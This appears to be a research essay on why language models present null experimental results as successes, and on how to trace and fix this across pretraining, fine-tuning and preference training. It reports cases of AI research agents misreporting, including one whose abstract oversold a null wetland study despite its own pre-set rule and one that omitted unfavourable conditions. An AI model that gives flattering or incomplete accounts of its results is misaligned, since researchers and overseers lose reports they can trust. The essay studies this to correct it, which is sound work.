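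The models also overreacted to evidence, raising or lowering their probabilities more than the outcomes justified. But inconclusive results changed those probabilities only a little on average, which suggests that the models do not usually mistake an inconclusive result for a positive one. An agent could still make too much of one encouraging subgroup after a null main result, but EDB-Bio does not test this.

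Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give better probabilities. They called the trained versions Ibis0. Two of these learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

This is a proper scoring rule, so a model scores highest on average by giving the probability that matches the evidence. If hypotheses of a certain kind are supported 30% of the time, a forecast of 30% loses 0.21 points on average, a forecast of 0% loses 0.30, and a forecast of 90% loses 0.57. Training removed most of the calibration error, and all the Ibis0 versions beat the constant 50% forecast in all three areas of biology. A third version, trained with a different proper scoring rule, had the best Brier score (0.177, against 0.25 for the constant forecast).

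Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration if the reward depends on what happened rather than on what a rater liked. However, training Ibis0 required tens of thousands of hypotheses with known outcomes, and the reward scored only the number the model gave. Ibis0 might still describe a null result as promising, because its reward does not penalise that.

### Spin without lost calibration

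A well-calibrated model can still present a null result as a success. When asked about the 61-versus-57 figures, a model could put a suitably low probability on the treatment working, then describe the results as "encouraging" in a summary because its raters liked summaries that sound hopeful. A calibration test would not detect this because it checks only the probability.

A model can also spin less after losing calibration. If it spins 40% of the time before preference training and sharpening reduces this to 27%, its summaries are more honest even though its probabilities are now too extreme. It might also become overconfident in the other direction and write that the trial proves the treatment useless. Lost calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success framing, and a rise in ECE after RLHF doesn't show that raters taught a model to spin.

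Measuring calibration is more useful when researchers also measure how the model words its conclusions. They could have a model estimate the probability that a treatment works and, in a separate conversation, write a conclusion from the same figures. A low estimate with an upbeat conclusion would suggest that the model has read the data correctly but is presenting them too favourably. If the estimate is also too high, the model has misjudged the evidence, perhaps because it expects most experiments to succeed. Running both tests before and after preference training would show whether the estimates or the wording had changed.

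## Which experiments could show that a training stage causes the framing?

Suppose researchers test a model's checkpoints on null trials and find that the rate of spin jumps from 20% to 65% during preference training. This shows when the spin increased, but not that the raters caused it, because a habit that surfaces during preference training may come from something the model learned at an earlier stage. To find the cause, researchers have to rerun the training with only one ingredient changed and see whether the rate of spin changes.

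### Why dating a habit doesn't explain it

Fine-tuning on chat conversations might simply push a base model towards the style of press releases. Spin would then appear during fine-tuning even if no example answer mentioned a null trial, because the model had already learned during pretraining how press releases describe such trials.

A base model and a tuned one also differ in several ways at once, including their training text, prompt format and usual answer length. A released "base" model may also have already been trained on instruction data. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two copies of the same checkpoint after further training, one of them with 7% instruction data added. That copy scored about 7 points higher on MMLU. If a base model has had similar data, comparing it with a tuned model could wrongly attribute to pretraining a habit that came from example answers.

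An experiment on refusals shows how much a later stage's effect can depend on earlier text. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and trained six copies on another 500 million tokens (word fragments), about 1% of the amount used to train it up to that point. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After fine-tuning, the web and safety copies refused harmful requests about equally often, but DPO then cut the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0.

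A checkpoint comparison would lead researchers to attribute both drops to DPO, which would be largely correct. But it would not reveal the 8-point difference, which came from pretraining text and had not shown up in tests after fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues also trained these two copies to compute greatest common divisors, rewarding only correct answers. Both learned the task equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. Since refusals fell even though the reward had nothing to do with them, a rise in spin during preference training doesn't prove that raters favoured spin.

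### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used swaps to trace 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. Most of their tests compare a neutral question with one that contains a nudge. To test anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a resource to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the nudge shifted the model's answers in the same direction as it shifts people's.

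They first measured how much scores vary by chance. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times each on the instruction data that the models' developers had used, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. Some scores varied widely, with OLMo's score for status-quo bias at −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in the three runs. Someone comparing single training runs could therefore mistake a chance difference for a causal effect. Averages over the three seeds were steadier and correlated moderately with the scores of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

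They then swapped the datasets. OLMo's instruction data was Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. Training each model on each dataset with three seeds gave 12 tuned models. If the biases came from the instruction data, models that shared a dataset should have had similar scores, but the scores grouped mainly by pretrained model. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate (1 is perfect, 0 means they overlap), was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping.

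The score of 0.104 was statistically significant but low, so the groups still overlapped heavily. In an analysis of individual scenarios, grouping by instruction data was also significant (0.034, against 0.066 for pretraining). Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that others had fully fine-tuned on two datasets. They conclude that pretraining creates the biases and fine-tuning modifies them.

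The bias closest to spin is the framing effect, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". These are its average scores:

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Changing the dataset made almost no difference, while changing the pretrained model made a large one. However, the developers' tuned T5 scored 0.44, higher than the developers' tuned OLMo (0.35). To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues had used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. For this bias, their lighter training did not reproduce the effect of the full version, so the swap may understate how much fine-tuning can change the bias.

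The experiment also doesn't test spin directly, because it measured choices on rating scales and the models wrote no conclusions. Optimism bias, which might seem relevant, stayed close to zero in all 12 models, so there was no effect to trace. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so grouping by pretrained model doesn't isolate the effect of the text. All the tuning was supervised, with no preference training, so the results don't test the influence of raters.

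### A two-by-two experiment

A direct test would vary the pretraining text and the preference labels separately. Researchers would pretrain one model on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with a small part replaced by neutrally worded reports of null results. Both models would get the same supervised fine-tuning. Two copies of each model would then go through preference training, one with the raters' raw labels and one with rebalanced labels that favour the neutral summary when a trial was null and the upbeat one when the treatment worked.

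Suppose the four resulting models spin null results at these invented rates:

| | Raw labels | Rebalanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 70% | 50% |
| Null-enriched corpus | 40% | 30% |

Changing both the corpus and the labels lowers spin by 40 points, from 70% to 30%. If the corpus changes first, it removes 30 points (70% to 40%) and the labels remove the other 10. If the labels change first, they remove 20 points (70% to 50%) and the corpus removes the other 20. The corpus therefore accounts for three quarters or half of the improvement, depending on the order.

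Averaging over the two orders gives the corpus 25 points and the labels 15. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it is a convention. When causes interact, "the share due to pretraining" has no single value, so publishing all four rates is more informative. The shares would also be different if the researchers added twice as many null reports. Neither change accounts for the remaining 30% of spin, which could come from the example answers, the prompt, or spin left in the corpus.

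An interaction in percentage points can arise from arithmetic alone. In the earlier examples, the same reward tilt raised spin by 45 points in one model and 35 in another. In log-odds, a fixed tilt always adds the same amount. In the table, using raw labels instead of rebalanced ones adds 0.85 to the log-odds of spin with the ordinary corpus but only 0.44 with the null-enriched one. The raw labels therefore raise spin less in the model trained on the null-enriched corpus for some reason other than arithmetic, and that needs an explanation.

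Detecting this interaction with 80% power would take about 700 conclusions from each model, compared with about 40 to detect the drop from 70% to 40%. Extra conclusions can't average out random variation between training runs, so each of the four versions would also need to be trained with several seeds.

### How published text and raters' preferences get mixed up

Raters read published text too, and they may favour answers that resemble it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major reason tuned models give uniform answers. They model an answer's reward as its real usefulness plus α times its log probability under a base model, which they use as a proxy for how familiar the text is.

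*Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. Raters found the answer that was more probable under a base model more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This is good evidence that people prefer typical text for reasons other than accuracy. Some of the effect could still be a preference for clear writing, which is also more probable under a base model.

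Adding this term to the idealised RLHF formula combines sharpening and reward tilt:

log-odds after = (1 + α/β) × log-odds before + Δu/β

Here Δu is how much more the raters like the spun conclusion for reasons other than familiarity. The estimates of α can't go straight into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Suppose α/β is 1.5 and Δu is zero. Preference training would then raise a base model's rate of spin from 76%, the rate in paediatric dentistry papers, to about 95%. It would lower a rate of 29%, the rate in cardiology papers after a neutral results section, to about 10%. A preference for good news would raise both rates, so comparing fields could help separate it from a preference for familiar text.

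Typicality bias complicates the two-by-two experiment because the null-enriched corpus changes what the model has read but not what the raters have read. If years of reading spun abstracts have made "encouraging" sound normal to raters, that preference will appear to come from the labels, even though it came from published text.

Preference training may not be the main source of typical writing, either. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had checkpoints from two model families write short stories and judge pairs of them. Measured with an outside base model, the tuned models' stories were more predictable than the base models', by 7 to 9% in one family and 24 to 25% in the other. Almost all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning, before DPO. As judges, the tuned models showed no detectable increase in preference for predictable stories, though with only ten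 writing prompts, the study can't rule out an increase of up to about 5 percentage points on the pairs that differed most. Developers who use models as judges might therefore have less reason to worry about typicality bias learned in tuning, at least for fiction.

The pretraining corpus can also influence the reward model, because developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used these models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships.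 In one pair that the same developer trained on the same preferences, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on about 100,000 or more comparisons mostly removed it, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Instruction tuning of the starting models could have produced the difference, but they found the same split in the purely pretrained versions.

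These tests used single words, so they don't show that reward models inherit a preference for spin. If they do, that could explain why the raw labels have less effect on the null-enriched model. Its reward model would have started from a network with less exposure to spin and learned a weaker preference for it from the same labels. Researchers could check by training both pretrained models with the same reward model. If the rate with rebalanced labels stayed at 30% and the raw labels now added the full 0.85, the null-enriched model with raw labels would spin 50% of the time instead of 40%. The corpus would have caused that 10-point difference through its effect on the reward model.

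### Changing the pretraining text

The corpus half of the experiment is expensive but has a close precedent. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because they learn from text about badly behaved AI systems. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI, and had the models choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios.

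The base model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. This fell to 9% when about 1% of the text was synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI. After all the models had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the one with the added text 9%. So the effect of pretraining text can survive preference training, which is the main requirement for a corpus explanation of spin.

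Another of their models was trained on extra text about badly behaved AI. It chose the harmful action more often than the ordinary model before post-training (51% against 45%), but less often afterwards. Testing only the base models would have wrongly suggested that the extra text makes the post-trained model more harmful. This is a reason to measure spin after post-training, even when the question is about the corpus.

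Tice and colleagues also trained a model on a corpus with most text about AI removed, and its base version chose the harmful action 31% of the time. Removing text tests what caused a habit better than adding text does, because it shows what the ordinary corpus contributed. For null results, researchers could remove spun abstracts from the corpus, or replace their conclusions with neutral ones, and measure how much spin remains in the model's output.

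Each of these pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so Tice and colleagues ran only one per condition. A gap of 25 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small reversal might be.

Smaller models are cheaper to train, so experiments on them could include several seeds. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares small language models trained on different corpora with the same training recipe and evaluation. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) crosses the source of web text with the proportion of code to make nine pretraining mixtures, then gives the resulting models, which have 240 million or 1 billion parameters, the same supervised fine-tuning. But a model that small may not understand what p = 0.66 means, and then its spin would be weak evidence about larger models.

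### Cheaper experiments

The causal test that needs the fewest resources changes only the reward. Researchers would take one supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and train it once with the raw labels and once with the rebalanced ones. Leng and colleagues' experiment with confidence scores used the same design. This comparison covers only the top row of the two-by-two table, where spin falls from 70% to 50%. It would show that the labels cause 20 points of spin in this model, but not that changing the corpus could have removed 30 points.

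The rater study outlined earlier could show whether the raters or the reward model introduced the preference for spin. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) makes a similar comparison, using pairs of answers altered to isolate one feature. If only the reward model favoured spin, correcting the raters' labels might not be enough.

Another option is continued pretraining, in which researchers train an existing base model a little longer before repeating its post-training. One copy would train on reports of null results with neutral conclusions, and another on the same reports with spun conclusions. If the first copy still spun null results less after post-training, the wording of the conclusions it trained on must have caused the difference.

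That wouldn't prove that journals caused the original habit. Neutral reports could offset a preference that came entirely from raters, because lowering the starting rate also lowers the final one. The result may also depend on when the model sees the reports. When Lu and colleagues gave two models the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, DPO cut refusals by an average of 21 points if the safety text came last and 36 if it came first. Continued pretraining puts the reports last, where they have the most influence, so it may exaggerate the effect they would have if scattered through the corpus.

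A failed attempt to change the framing could be just as misleading. The benefit of the same 500 million tokens of safety text shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the base model had already seen 4 trillion tokens. Adding a small batch of null reports might likewise have no effect on a fully trained model, even if journal articles had shaped its style.

Researchers can also compare output probabilities without any training. They would give two checkpoints the same null trial and calculate the probability each assigns to a fixed spun conclusion and a fixed neutral one. The change in log-odds between the checkpoints estimates the tilt. A rise from 20% to 65% gives 2.0, the value of Δr/β in the original example. If the models share a vocabulary, researchers could also add this difference to another base model's log probabilities to see whether that produces spin too.

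Christian and colleagues use a similar calculation to describe the difference between two models as an implicit reward. They weight each token's difference by the average of the two models' probabilities for that token, because otherwise tokens that neither model would write can dominate. But the calculation can produce a "reward" from almost any two models. When they applied it to Gemma and Llama, neither of which came from the other, the "reward" favoured "Freedom" over "Love". An implicit reward for spin would therefore describe what changed between two checkpoints without proving that any rater had rewarded spin.

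Data attribution tries to trace a behaviour to individual training examples. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does this for behaviours that emerge in OLMo 2 during DPO, by comparing numerical representations of the preference pairs with those of the behaviours. In some mundane examples, the model's replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34 after DPO, and it used bold text roughly six times as often.

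The same method could search for preference pairs that taught a model to spin null results. The 100 closest matches would only be candidates, since an example can resemble a behaviour without causing it. To test them, researchers could reverse those 100 labels, retrain from the same checkpoint, and compare the result with reversing 100 random labels. Tracing spin to pretraining documents would be harder because thousands of abstracts may each contribute a little, so removing any one would change almost nothing. It would make more sense to remove whole groups, such as all the spun oncology abstracts, and test whether spin falls more in oncology than in other fields.

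## Which remedy would each result support?

Once researchers know the training stage at which a model starts to present null results as successes, developers still have to decide what to change. The obvious choice is to change that stage. The table lists each possible finding with the remedy this reasoning suggests and a check that would confirm the remedy works.

| Finding | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|
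| Base and tuned models spin equally often | Add neutral reports of null results to the corpus, or use prompts that evoke Registered Reports | Repeat the same post-training after changing the corpus, and see if the tuned model spins less. For prompts, change only the description of the publication |
| Spin appears with supervised fine-tuning | Rewrite the example answers that oversell results | Retrain the same base model on the rewritten answers. Spin should return to the base model's rate |
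| Spin appears with preference training | Change the rater instructions, the labels or the reward | Retrain the same fine-tuned checkpoint, changing one of these at a time |
| Spin appears only under certain prompts | Reword the task | Give the model the same figures with both wordings, including trials where the treatment worked |
| Tuning merely sharpens a tendency of the base model | Raise the sampling temperature or train less strongly | Spin should fall in fields where the base model usually spins, and rise where it seldom does |
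| Spin falls with tuning but persists | Do more of the same tuning | Spin should keep falling as the training data grow, while the model still reports real benefits |

More than one finding can apply to the same model. Supervised fine-tuning might halve the rate of spin, and preference training might then double it. The base and final models would have the same rate, even though the raters had undone an improvement. Equal rates suggest that the corpus is the source of the spin only if the checkpoints in between have the same rate too.

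If a model learned the habit in pretraining, the easiest remedy is a prompt with a heading that presents the study as a Registered Report, accepted before anyone knew the results. A base model continues whatever document it receives, so the heading might lead it to imitate authors who had less reason to oversell. Scheel and colleagues' comparison makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because they counted how many Registered Reports had positive results and didn't examine how authors worded null results. The heading also implies that null results are common, so it might make the model understate the benefits of treatments that work. A plain request for a neutral conclusion would avoid mislabeling studies that weren't Registered Reports, and researchers should compare the two prompts.

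Raising the temperature has a practical limit. Kadavath and colleagues corrected the probabilities of single answer letters by setting the temperature to 2.5, but a model that picked every word of a summary at that temperature would probably write nonsense. The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested also overgeneralised more at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0.

Weaker training is more practical, and it also reduces a reward tilt. In the running example, doubling the drift penalty β halves the tilt from 2 to 1, so the tuned model spins 40% of the time instead of 65%. But weaker training also reduces the effect of everything else the raters taught the model, including good behavior.

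### Adding failures to the training text

Chauhan proposes databases of null results for training AI-scientist systems, along with public disclosure of what their training corpora contain. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* also argues for publishing failures, but warns that many careless reports could be worse than leaving failures unpublished. It sorts failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which. The distinction matters for wording because a model that reads "the treatment had no effect" after both a sound trial of 4,000 patients and a botched trial of 40 may learn to treat botched trials as evidence of no effect.

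The best evidence that models can learn from failures comes from chemistry. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that had learned to predict the products of chemical reactions from about 396,000 reactions in US patents, which mostly record successes. They then trained it further on one family of reactions, using either 22 or 220 successful examples. They trained one version with ordinary fine-tuning on the successes alone, and the other with reinforcement learning, in which a classifier trained on the successes and 748 failures scored the model's predictions.

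| Successful examples | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

The figures are accuracies on reactions that work, averaged over five splits of the data. Training on failures helped when successes were scarce, but ordinary fine-tuning did better when there were ten times as many successes. The gain of 3.7 points is only about twice the variation between splits.

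Toniato and colleagues generated the 748 failures by moving a halogen atom to the wrong position in the product, rather than collecting them from laboratory experiments. They also tried their method on real screening experiments, counting yields of 1% or less as failures. When few successes were available, the method raised accuracy on the test set slightly, from 42.7% to 44.1%.

*FREA* (2026) compares two versions of another chemistry model that trained on the same successful reactions for the same length of time. One version also learned to rank each recorded reaction above a generated alternative. Its average AUC for separating feasible reactions from infeasible ones was 0.752, against 0.714 for the other version. Each version was trained only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

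The mix of outcomes matters as well as the number of examples. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues gave their training data the same excess of successes as the published literature. The correlation between the model's predictions and the real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Adding a few thousand varied examples improved predictions substantially, so a useful collection of failures doesn't have to be enormous.

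All of these experiments tested predictions, and none of the models wrote a conclusion. A model that learns from failed reactions could stop expecting too many successes and still describe a failure as "encouraging". To change the wording, the added training text has to show null results followed by fair conclusions.

Raw laboratory records would therefore have limited use here. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that electronic lab notebooks could help chemists share failed reactions. An entry that reads "no product" would help predict reactions, but it contains no conclusion for a language model to imitate.

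Developers could instead generate the reports, much as Toniato and colleagues generated failed reactions. Developers could simulate thousands of null trials, calculate the intervals, and attach a neutral conclusion to each trial. The collection should also include simulated trials where the treatment works, or the model might learn that every trial fails.

### Changing what raters reward

If raters cause the spin, developers could start by showing them the data. A rater who sees 61 against 57, with an interval from −7 to +11, might notice that "encouraging" isn't justified.

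Extra information may not be enough. Peer reviewers usually have the whole manuscript, but *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study where they failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of reports and, in about 15% of cases, asked the authors to add some. It would probably help more to ask specifically whether the main outcome showed a difference and whether the summary makes that clear. Yun and colleagues' models were much less influenced by spin when they had to look for it first.

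Developers could also rebalance the labels, as in the two-by-two experiment, but the new labels have to cover successful trials as well as null ones. Labels for null trials alone might teach the model that vague caution is always safe.

Suppose we test two models on 100 null trials and 100 trials with a clear benefit. The original model spins 65 of the null results and describes 98 of the benefits fairly. The second is the same model after training on new labels for null trials only, and it writes that nearly all findings "should be interpreted with caution". It spins none of the null results but describes only 30 of the benefits fairly. A test that used only null trials would give the second model a perfect score, even though it describes fewer of the 200 results fairly than the original does (130 versus 133).

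Raters should therefore reward a summary for expressing doubt only when it explains what is in doubt. For example, "The data are consistent with anything from a moderate harm to a moderate benefit" gives the reader information about the trial, while "More research is needed" could follow almost any study.

If the reward model alone prefers spin, it will need training on more comparisons between responses that differ only in framing. Corrected confidence rewards and proper scoring rules would not be enough, because they don't change the language model's wording.

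### Correcting the finished report

Developers and users can also leave the model as it is and control the report it produces. A fixed template could require every report to start with the main outcome, as chosen before the experiment. For the 61-versus-57 trial, it might look like this:

> The main outcome was improvement, which occurred in 61 of 200 in the treatment group and 57 of 200 in the control group. The difference was 2 percentage points (95% interval −7 to +11). This did not meet the criterion for success, which required the interval to be entirely above zero.

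A program could fill in these fields from the analysis files so the model can't spin them. It would need to track what each number measures, since research agents often attach a number from the results to the wrong quantity. For machine-learning experiments, the template should also include the number of runs and how the agent chose which run to report.

Cancer trials show how useful this could be. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026), Windisch and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-o1 whether trials had met their main outcome. Of 104 null trials, it mistook ten for successes when it saw only the conclusion, but classified them correctly when it saw the title and full abstract. Six of those ten conclusions didn't mention the main outcome, one reported an improvement only in a subgroup, and one didn't make clear which outcome was the main one. The last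 two weren't misleading, but GPT-o1 mistook the control treatment, which had done better, for the new one.

The same test could check a model's finished report. A second model would read only the conclusion and answer whether the experiment had met its main target. If it answered incorrectly, the report would go back for revision. But this test would miss a lot of mild spin, because a conclusion can admit that the main outcome was null and still make the treatment sound promising. The test flagged about 10% of the null cancer trials, whereas Khan and colleagues found spin in 48% of conclusions in their cardiology sample.

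Journals already have reporting checklists, with disappointing results. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* scored 182 abstracts on a 16-item checklist and found an average of only 4.6. This is better evidence that authors ignore checklists than that checklists don't work. According to *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy*, current guidelines also don't address spin directly. Software has an advantage over journals because it can reject a report until the required fields are complete.

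A template does not rule out spin later in the report. Nine of the cardiology abstracts stated that the main outcome was non-significant and then emphasised other results. A person or another model still has to check the rest of the report.

The evidence on human review is mixed. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* summarises a randomised trial in which Ghannad and colleagues (2021) tested an editorial intervention against spin in abstract conclusions and found no significant effect. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* concludes that peer review reduced spin in reports to PCORI, an American funder of medical research.

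An AI reviewer can also rerun the analysis, which few journal reviewers have time to do. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a research agent based on GPT-6.1-Sol choose a question, run a study and write a paper, and reported five such runs. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to the agent's records, then reviewed each first draft. It reran the analysis, checked that the plans came before the results, and listed problems.

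The reported numbers reproduced in all five runs. The most important problems were in how the agent had interpreted them, and one abstract gave a clear example of success framing. That study tested whether embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite images, help match wetlands with similar water conditions. The agent had planned null controls that used shuffled embeddings or other random seeds. These changed the results as much as the real embeddings did, so there was no good evidence that the embeddings had helped.

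Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for how to qualify its claim. But it didn't follow the rule in the abstract of its first draft, and presented the improvement anyway. After the review, the agent rewrote the main result as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

In another run, the draft's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. The agent added the missing conditions after the review. Across the five papers, it accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part.

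This is good evidence that a reviewer with access to the records can find success framing and get an agent to correct it. It doesn't show how much the review improved the papers overall. Two other AI models rated the final papers, but they didn't rate the first drafts for comparison, and Fujimura didn't run the system without a reviewer. An agent that accepts nearly every criticism might also accept wrong ones. (Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted Fujimura's paper from the project's records.)

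A reviewer model from another company may also be less independent than it seems. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that extended published papers. For the materials-science papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model and 0.39 for answers about different papers. Models that propose such similar hypotheses might also accept the same conclusions that present null results as successes. A reviewer should therefore get the original records and answer specific questions, rather than give a general opinion of the paper.

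### Where a habit starts and where to correct it

The table of remedies assumes that developers should correct a habit at the stage where it starts. Another stage may be cheaper.

Suppose a model spins 65% of null results after pretraining, and its raters are indifferent to spin. The table would suggest changing the corpus, but preference training could also reduce the rate. Reducing it to 10% requires lowering the log-odds of spin from 0.62 to −2.20, a reward tilt of −2.82. With β at 0.1, the neutral conclusion would need a reward only 0.28 higher than the spun one, which corresponds to raters preferring the neutral conclusion 57% of the time.

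This calculation assumes idealised RLHF, and a real model might not apply the lesson to new kinds of experiments. Still, a modest preference among raters could correct a strong habit from pretraining.

A habit that comes from raters is harder to correct through the corpus. In the original example, preference training raises spin from 20% to 65%. To bring the final rate back to 20% without changing the reward, developers would have to reduce the base model's rate to about 3%.

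The chemistry experiments also show that developers can correct a gap in the corpus after pretraining. Toniato and colleagues started with a model that had learned mostly from successful reactions, then used reinforcement learning to teach it about failures. *FREA* describes similar training that ranks real reactions above generated ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites Toniato and colleagues' results in support of publishing more failures. Those results support using failure data, but they don't show that it has to go into the pretraining text.

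Itzhak and colleagues' call for remedies in pretraining has a similar problem. They swapped two instruction datasets, neither of which was designed to reduce biases. This can't show how well a corrective dataset would work, so their result alone doesn't establish that the remedy has to come in pretraining.

There are still good reasons to correct a habit at its source, including that the correction may last longer. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the model with extra safety text in its pretraining lost fewer of its refusals when it later trained on an unrelated maths task. Spin that developers remove with preference training might likewise return when a customer fine-tunes the model for something else.

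Researchers could test this by correcting spin through the corpus in one copy of a model and through the labels in another, then training both on the same unrelated task and measuring spin again. Correcting the corpus would also benefit every model built on the same base, whereas developers might have to correct the labels again for each one.

Publishing failed experiments is the right remedy if agents keep proposing experiments that have already failed. If six laboratories have each abandoned the same experiment without reporting it, a model can't learn about those failures from a change to the reward for tone or find them with a search tool. Publication is a much less direct remedy for a model that has all the figures but describes them too favorably.

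### Measures worth taking now

A template that puts the main outcome first is worth using now, because it works wherever the spin comes from and takes little work to set up if the software already stores the main result. Independent review is worth adding for research agents. In Fujimura's runs, reviews took 20 to 73 minutes, compared with the 6.5 to 11.7 hours the agents spent on each draft. The reviewer should also check the final version, since a revision can introduce new errors.

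Users should remove requests for "exciting" findings from their prompts and say clearly that a null result is acceptable. They shouldn't rely on this alone, because Fujimura told the agent to submit negative results as they were, and its first draft still oversold the wetland study. Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy made overgeneralisation more common, so users should test any new wording on trials with known results.

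Developers can do more because they have access to the checkpoints. They could run a fixed set of null and successful trials after each training stage, which would take little compute and help locate the source of the spin. If they already collect preference judgments, they could also add comparisons between neutral and spun summaries, with the data visible to raters. These comparisons are reasonable to try even before the source is known, because they could remove raters' preference for spin or offset a habit from pretraining.

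Rebuilding a pretraining corpus just to reduce spin is much harder to justify at this point, because it would be expensive and most of the spin could remain if raters are the main cause. Researchers have good reasons to publish null results anyway, since this saves others from repeating the same failed experiments.
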